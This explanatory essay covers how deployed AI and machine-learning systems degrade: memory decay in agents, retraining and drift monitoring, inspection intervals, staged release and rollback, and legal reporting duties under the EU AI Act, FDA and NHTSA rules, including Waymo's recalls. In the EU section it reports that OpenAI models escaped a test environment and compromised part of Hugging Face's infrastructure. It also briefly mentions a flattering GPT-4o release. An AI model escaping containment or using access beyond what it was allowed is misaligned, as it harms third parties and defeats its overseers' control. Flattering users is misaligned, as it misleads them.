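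Agents can get worse even when the model and the facts stay the same, because many keep notes from earlier sessions. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. One stored the whole history and searched it for passages relevant to each question. As similar entries accumulated, the search found the right one less often. Accuracy on facts that never changed fell by 37 percentage points between the 8th session and the 50th with each of two GPT models.

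The agent rarely said that it didn't know. Instead, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else, though the test discouraged it from declining to answer by asking for only a value. Because this problem grows with use, it is probably the closest thing to wear in a learned system.

These results don't establish a shelf life that applies to all models. An operator with several years of labelled data can estimate one for its own model by repeating Vela and colleagues' experiment, training on the early years and testing on each later month to find when performance becomes unacceptable.

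### Retraining on a schedule

Williams, Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), using records of 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. Their model estimates each patient's probability of admission when the patient arrives. The sum of these probabilities is a forecast of the number of beds the hospital will need that day, typically about 38. They simulated five years of use with different retraining schedules and measured how far the daily forecast was from the real number.

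| Retrained | Average error, in beds per day |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Every two weeks | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining was almost as good as weekly. Among the longer schedules, retraining less often didn't always give worse results, probably because performance depended on whether the few retrainings fell just before or just after a big change. Much of the decline in accuracy came after the start of 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19. By 2024, a model trained only once had an average error of 10.6 beds a day.

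A hospital that monitored only the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, could have underestimated the problem. The untouched model still ranked patients fairly well (its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799), but it predicted far too few admissions, and the staff needed the total.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the same group found a similar pattern at a hospital for adults and children. The average error was 7.4 beds a day without retraining and between 4.0 and 4.5 with quarterly or half-yearly retraining. Even the retrained models' errors grew over the six years. Each retraining used all the data collected so far, so data reflecting recent changes made up only a small part of it.

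Some models need retraining more often. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts engagement with questions on an online forum. Its AUC rose to about 0.80 at each quarterly retraining but was usually between 0.65 and 0.70, so most of the gain seems to have disappeared well before the next retraining.

The best schedule also depends on money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats it as a trade-off between the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the likely performance of future models. A simple version assumes that retraining costs C, fully restores the model, and is followed by steady decline, with each day of age adding g to the daily cost of mistakes. If the operator retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

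C/T + gT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/g). If retraining and testing cost $2,000 and g is $10, the operator should retrain every 20 days. If they cost four times as much, the best interval only doubles, to 40 days.

C has to include the work of the people who check the new model. At the children's hospital, computers could retrain the model in about five minutes, so computing time was hardly an obstacle.

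### Retraining after an alarm

*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) reports that fixed schedules are the most common policy for retraining models that manage computer systems. The alternative is to retrain only when a monitor detects a change. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof et al., 2025) compared the two policies at the Dutch bank ING, on models that forecast how much processing power and memory eight machines will need. The bank was retraining every month. A drift detector that checked the data for changes, without using the models' errors, would have cut retrainings by 50% to 67%.

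Forecasting errors changed by less than 7% in either direction for 15 of the 16 models. The other model's error rose by 19.2%. That model covered a machine whose workload changed suddenly and briefly, and the detector cannot raise a new alarm while it collects new reference data after the last one. The first retraining may also have come too early to include enough of the new pattern. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest keeping the monthly schedule for machines like this one. Many of the other models hardly declined even without retraining, so neither policy could improve them much.

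*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) tests a program that learns when to update a model that predicts flight delays. The program updated the model far less often than a regular schedule did, and the model had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of delays found with the share of delay predictions that were right. However, the model was hardly better than chance under any update policy. Its F1 score was 0.21 with the learned policy, but since about 17.5% of the flights were late, predicting a delay for every flight would have scored about 0.30. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence about when to retrain.

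An alarm doesn't always mean that a model needs full retraining. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* distinguishes *level drift*, in which the overall risk changes but the factors keep their relative weights, from *structural drift*, in which the weights change. In its intensive-care data, the model still ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths in the final period. Recalibration corrects level drift by adjusting the baseline risk without changing the rest of the model. A smaller change is also less likely to remove behaviour that users want.

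Recalibration doesn't always restore a model's accuracy. *Emerging algorithmic bias* studied three models of surgical outcomes over ten years, during which monitoring triggered between two and six recalibrations of each model. These stabilised the calibration of the models for death and pneumonia but didn't restore their accuracy. The readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy.

A sensible policy is to retrain regularly where it is cheap, and to use alarms to catch sudden changes between scheduled retrainings. Where labels arrive soon enough, the alarms should track the model's measured performance, since a change in the data may be harmless. The operator should compare each retrained model with the old one before releasing it. Retraining can make a model worse if its own predictions have affected the labels, as with the hospital that rationed ECMO.

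### How much warning does a failing model give?

Inspections prevent failures only if they happen often enough. Let W be the warning interval, the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the failure itself. If staff inspect every T days, a sign may appear just after an inspection, and they won't find it until T days later. They then have W − T days in which to act. The schedule works only if

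T + time to get a result + time to fix the problem ≤ W.

Suppose the email filter's error rate is 3% and rises by half a percentage point a month. The company regards 4% as a potential failure and 6% as a functional failure, so W, the time between the two, is four months. If labelling a sample takes half a month, and retraining and testing take another month and a half, the company must check at least every two months. With 1,000 labelled messages, the measured rate typically differs from the true rate by about 0.6 points, so one check could easily miss that the rate has passed 4%. Checking every month gives the company a second chance to detect this in time.

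Checks can also become more frequent as a system's condition worsens. On one jet engine, mechanics inspect the guide vanes every 600 hours while any burnt patch is less than half an inch across, then every 200, then 75, then 30 hours as the damage grows. An operator could check a model monthly while its error rate is low and weekly as the error rate approaches the limit.

This method works best when performance declines gradually. Near misses can also serve as a warning. If the travel agency's script has to block more routes over closed roads each month, the assistant is getting worse even though no customer has received a dangerous itinerary. Other signs come from outside the system and can't be found by monitoring conversations. For example, a government may announce a new visa rule weeks before it takes effect, which gives someone who reads the announcements time to update the assistant.

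Many failures give no useful warning. A software bug, a bad update or a visa rule that changes overnight can make a working system fail at once. A long good record doesn't guarantee that a decline will be slow. Vela and colleagues' neural network, for example, was accurate for a year before it deteriorated. For such failures, the agency needs frequent checks to detect them after they happen, or a design that prevents them.

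### How often should the agency check a hidden function?

Suppose a hidden function fails after M days on average, and staff test it every T days and repair it immediately if it has failed. If T is much shorter than M, the chance of a failure in any one interval is about T/M. A failure is about equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so it lasts T/2 on average before the next test. The fraction of time for which the function is out of action is therefore about

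(T/M) × (T/2) / T = T/(2M).

If the visa warning breaks every 200 days on average and the agency can accept a broken warning 5% of the time, it can leave T = 2 × 200 × 0.05 = 20 days between tests. Weekly test trips would reduce the time the warning is broken to about 1.8%.

The approximation errs slightly on the safe side. Nowlan and Heap describe an item that fails every 2,000 hours on average and is tested every 500. The formula gives 12.5% as the share of time it is out of action, whereas they calculate 11%. They report that when safety isn't at stake, airlines often aim for a hidden function to work 95% of the time, which here would require a test every 200 hours.

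This assumes that each test gives an immediate and correct result. The agency's test trips come close, since the assistant answers within minutes and the right answer is known. An audit of real conversations takes longer because staff have to collect and label enough of them. If that takes D days and the repair takes R days, the fraction becomes roughly

(T/2 + D + R)/M.

The audit takes four days and the repair takes two, so the agency must start an audit every eight days to stay within 5%. If the audit took ten days, the agency could not stay within 5% however often it started one.

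Audits can also miss a failure. If each audit has only a two-in-three chance of detecting it, the average wait for detection doubles from half the interval between audits to the full interval. The agency would then have to start an audit every four days. It might be better to spend the same effort on larger samples, or on test trips with known answers.

M is the hardest number to find. For new equipment, Nowlan and Heap assume a deliberately high failure rate and adjust the interval as results come in. That caution seems right for learned systems too, because Wu's assistant had 22 silent failures in eight weeks, though these were spread over many functions.

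The formula also assumes that failures are equally likely at any time. But many failures of learned systems follow a change to the model, the prompt or a connected program. The agency should therefore run its test trips after every such change and use the 20-day limit only between changes.

### Updates as a cause of failure

*Regression tests*, the usual first defence against a bad update, rerun a fixed set of cases to check that whatever worked before still works. The agency could include cases for every past failure and every requirement on its full list. These tests are good at catching old failures that return, but they miss failures that no case covers, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only after a session had been idle.

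Comparing the old and new versions case by case is more informative than comparing their averages. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions that call for a visa warning. The old one misses 20 and the new one misses 15, with five misses in common. The new version has therefore fixed 15 cases and broken 10. Someone should read those 10 before release, because they may all involve refugee travel documents. The evidence of improvement is also weak, since two equally good versions would produce a result at least this favourable to the new one about a fifth of the time.

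In a *staged release*, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users first. If 5% of the agency's customers use it for a week, it will handle about 115 conversations that need a visa warning. If it misses 6% of warnings, about seven travellers will be affected, compared with about 140 if every customer had received it. If staff check all 115 conversations and stop the release at six misses, they have about a 69% chance of catching this failure and about a 3% chance of stopping a version that misses only 2% of warnings. The old version should run alongside for comparison, because a change in the customers or the visa rules affects both versions.

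Staged release works best for failures that people notice quickly. CrowdStrike's faulty rule crashed computers almost at once, so sending it to a few first would have exposed the problem. Staged release can miss failures that users like or can't see, as OpenAI's small trial did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Systems also still need a separate test on small groups, such as travellers with refugee documents.

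*Rollback*, or returning to the previous version, is often the quickest remedy because engineers can do it before they understand the cause of a failure. But someone has to notice the failure first, which took weeks in some of Anthropic's incidents. Rollback also helps only if the update caused the failure. If a visa rule has changed, for example, the older model will probably be wrong too.

Restoring the old model won't recover facts that the new one deleted from the system's memory, so an operator should save a copy of the memory before any update. Zhu and colleagues found that when a model regularly rewrites its own notes as the system's memory, replacing the model partway through could make the system lose facts it had kept until then. In the worst case, which started with Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of stored facts lost was 64 percentage points higher than in a matching run without the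 replacement. Systems that stored the original text or separate items were almost unaffected.

The ability to roll back is a hidden function. Efficient Plant's *Understanding Hidden Failures in RCM Analyses* (2003) describes two components, such as pumps, that run side by side when one would be enough. If neither has its own indicator, one can fail unnoticed until the other fails too. A stored model can also become useless without anyone noticing if its supplier withdraws it or another program changes the format of its data. The agency should therefore switch a test copy of the whole system back to the previous version from time to time and run the test trips on that copy.

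## What counts as a failure in law, and what must be reported?

If the travel agency finds that its assistant has been missing visa warnings, it can fix the problem and contact the affected customers. Whether it must also tell a regulator depends on what the law counts as a failure. Like engineers, lawmakers can't hold a system to a complete specification, because nobody has written one.

### The provider's stated purpose

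Under the European Union's AI Act, the *provider* is the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include products that already need outside safety approval, safety components of such products, and systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

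Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends mainly on its *intended purpose*, which is the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents (Mondaq, *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Regulators can apply this test without knowing the right output for every input, but it gives the provider a lot of influence over its own duties. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 limit that influence. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they presume that a broadly marketed, multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded them in all its documents. Excluding them only in the terms of service may not be enough.

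Providers of high-risk systems must report *serious incidents*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition, an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
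- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the draft, a system malfunctions if one of its functions doesn't work as intended or if it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documents. The draft's examples include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy, so a model can malfunction even when its code runs without errors. But the provider has to report a malfunction only if it leads to one of the four harms.

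The link between a system and the harm can be indirect. If a model wrongly marks a scan as low-risk and a doctor therefore misses a disease, the model's mistake counts as a cause. For fundamental rights, the Commission would narrow the duty to breaches that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region. The Act itself doesn't state this limit. The Commission reasonably wants to spare authorities many reports that need no action, but no single victim can see a large-scale breach, because someone who is refused a loan knows only about their own refusal.

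The travel agency would probably have nothing to report, even if its assistant missed every visa warning. Travel advice isn't on the list of high-risk uses, and a lost holiday isn't one of the four harms.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These periods start when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

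The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The Commission's draft includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider, so a quick rollback could conflict with this rule. Before restoring an older model, a provider should send the authorities at least a short first report, and it should keep a full copy of the faulty version and its logs.

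### When the EU rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the Act and still applies from the original date, 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were among those postponed, so for now the reporting duty covers almost no systems.

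Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If retraining counts as a significant change, some providers will have a reason not to retrain old models. At the children's hospital in Perth, the model that nobody retrained made by far the worst forecasts.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out *post-market monitoring*, actively collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use. The 2026 regulation replaces the Commission's planned mandatory template for the monitoring plan with guidance and a voluntary template, to be published by 2 September 2027. Providers can fit the plan to their own systems, but they also have more freedom to choose what they measure. A provider that tracks only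 an overall success rate could miss the kind of failure that affected travellers with refugee documents.

Separate rules require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the model-hosting company Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

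### Medical devices in the United States

US medical-device law also defines failure by what the manufacturer intended. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device's intended use from its labelling, advertising and similar evidence. Under Part 803 of the FDA's regulations, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise doesn't perform as intended. Those specifications include every claim in the labelling. The manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Unlike the AI Act, this rule can apply before anyone has been hurt.

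The rule works best when a malfunction is visible in a single case, as when a pump stops. Suppose a tumour detector is labelled as finding 90% of tumours. One missed tumour is consistent with that claim, so a radiologist who notices it has little reason to suspect a malfunction. If the detector starts to find only 80%, it no longer performs as labelled, but nobody can tell this from one patient. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device but don't have to report malfunctions, so the manufacturer may not have the cases it needs to detect the drop.

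A claim in a device's labelling can also be based on the wrong measure. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, looked useful only when researchers included predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. If the labelling claim for a device covered only its score over all predictions, the device could meet that claim and still be useless for early warning. To count this as a failure in law, somebody would have to argue that early warning was part of the device's intended use.

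In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then retrain the model within the plan without a new application for each version, as long as the intended use stays the same. The plan's test criteria set a performance standard for each new version, but they don't show whether the current version is getting worse between updates.

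In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. It asked which measurements manufacturers and hospitals rely on, where their data comes from and what prompts them to investigate a decline. The request didn't create any new duties.

### A safety defect without a broken part

Under US statute, a defect can lie in a vehicle's performance as well as in its components or materials, so a vehicle can be defective without a broken part. According to Koopman and Widen, the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), treats a behaviour, design flaw or other issue as a safety defect if it can associate that issue with a pattern of losses. NHTSA can then require a recall, which for software often means an update.

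One recall involved a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour because its makers had programmed it to. The software met its specification, but the specified behavior broke traffic law. Another recall followed at least 14 collisions with emergency vehicles that injured 15 people and killed one. Investigators hadn't found a specific error they could reproduce, but the crashes had two things in common. The system could operate in conditions it wasn't designed for, and it did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

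This is close to Nowlan and Heap's approach, because people first find the results unacceptable and then look for the cause. The underlying test is whether a defect poses an "unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the carmakers' standard that relies heavily on written requirements, defines the same phrase as a risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. The risk is therefore judged by society's values, which may differ from those of the car's owner.

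One drawback of looking for patterns is that losses must accumulate before a pattern appears. NHTSA also has to hear about them.

### Waymo's average and its construction zones

On 5 November 2026, three driverless taxis run by Waymo drove into a construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market. It said the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

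Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in April and May. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that, according to the recall filing, the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In the terms of ISO 21448, the first would be an insufficiency of specification and the second a performance insufficiency. The "and/or" suggests that Waymo couldn't, or didn't need to, attribute every case to one or the other. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July after a software update, but its cars were entering construction zones again by November.

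An earlier Waymo recall, issued in December 2025, followed a similar course. The school district of Austin, Texas, had sent a letter listing 19 occasions when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. At least five came after Waymo had told the district that it had fixed the software. Waymo has also recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because some drove into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). By the end of November 2026, it had issued two more recalls on a single day, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

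Yet Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports the company's finding that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the analysis covered more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. These figures are Waymo's own, but the Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and also found that crashes per million miles are falling, even though the number of accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew.

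Failures in construction zones barely change an average of this kind. An 82% reduction means 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100. If driving into closed lanes caused one more, the reduction would still be 81%. The incidents of 5 November caused none, because nobody was hit. The average is also weak evidence about freeways in particular. Waymo began freeway rides only in late 2025 and paused them in May, so most of the miles behind the figure were probably on ordinary streets.

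The best argument for relying on the average is that a ban can lead to more deaths and injuries. Passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may go with a human driver, which is more dangerous if human drivers crash more often there. A regulator should take this seriously, though Koopman and Widen report that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall benefit when deciding on defects. But the people at risk in a construction zone are the workers, who gain little from safer taxi rides elsewhere. The failure was also specific and had come back after a fix, so the DMV could restrict freeway driving and leave the rest of the service running. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has in effect added performance standards for particular functions, much as the travel agency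 set a separate limit for dangerous suggestions.

### What developers and deployers can see

Much of the evidence regulators need is hard to get. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, investigated why for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that publishes technical guidance. They held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring. The last column of the table applies each category to the travel assistant.

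| Category | What it checks | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The system still works as intended | Does it still warn people who need a visa? |
| Operational | The service is consistent | Does it answer when many customers write at once? |
| Human factors | Outputs are good and people can understand the system | Do customers realise that it can't book? |
| Security | The system resists attack and misuse | Can someone trick it into revealing another customer's plans? |
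| Compliance | The system follows laws and standards | Does it store passport details lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | The system benefits people widely | Does it send too many tourists to one village? |

The first category raises a familiar problem, because "as intended" has little meaning until somebody has decided what they intend. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The right measurements also depend heavily on how a system is used, which makes it hard to build one monitoring tool for many products. For example, the travel agency's visa check would be useless to a hospital.

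Even a company that knows what to measure may lack the data. A model's developer often can't see how a product uses the model unless the deployer shares that information, and the deployer can't see the training data or the model's internal workings. Useful logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, or that it has promised business customers to keep private. Privacy rules can also limit access within a company, as in 2025, when they restricted which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read.

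Public incident databases fill only part of the gap. Rao and colleagues mention three, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each has its own inclusion criteria, so their totals aren't comparable. A workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends too much on news coverage. Journalists can't report a failure that nobody noticed, so a low count is poor evidence that a type of failure is rare.

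The NIST study summarizes attendees' views and the papers it reviewed. It doesn't measure how common each obstacle is, and it imposes no duties.

### Would these rules catch a silent failure?

Most of the legal duties begin when somebody learns of a problem.

| Rule | What counts as a failure | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident reporting | An incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm | The provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
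| EU post-market monitoring | Performance that no longer meets the Act's requirements | The system is in use |
| US device reports | A malfunction that could seriously hurt someone if repeated | The manufacturer becomes aware of it |
| US vehicle defects | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk | The manufacturer or NHTSA identifies it |
| California freeway ban | A hazard to public safety | The DMV learns of it |

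Only the EU's monitoring duty clearly requires a company to look for failures that nobody has reported. The other rules can still address a silent failure once someone finds it, as the Austin school district did with the buses.

If a driverless car drives through a closed freeway lane, hits nothing and isn't filmed, the incident might never be reported. NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving since 2021, but this isn't a crash. California's new rules require companies to report system failures, but the company could argue that the software worked normally and merely gave another hazard too much priority. The company might find the mistake in its own logs, but only if someone compared the car's route with a record of lane closures.

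Suppose a recruitment system in the EU rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The applicants don't know why they were rejected, and the employer still fills its vacancies. Article 73 wouldn't lead to a report, because nobody is aware of an incident. Once the postponed rules apply, the monitoring duty could expose the problem if the provider compares rejection rates between groups. That comparison requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 regulation allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect bias when no alternative would work, but forbids them to pass it to anyone else. The employer may therefore hold records that would reveal the failure but be unable to share them with the provider, which has the duty to look for it.
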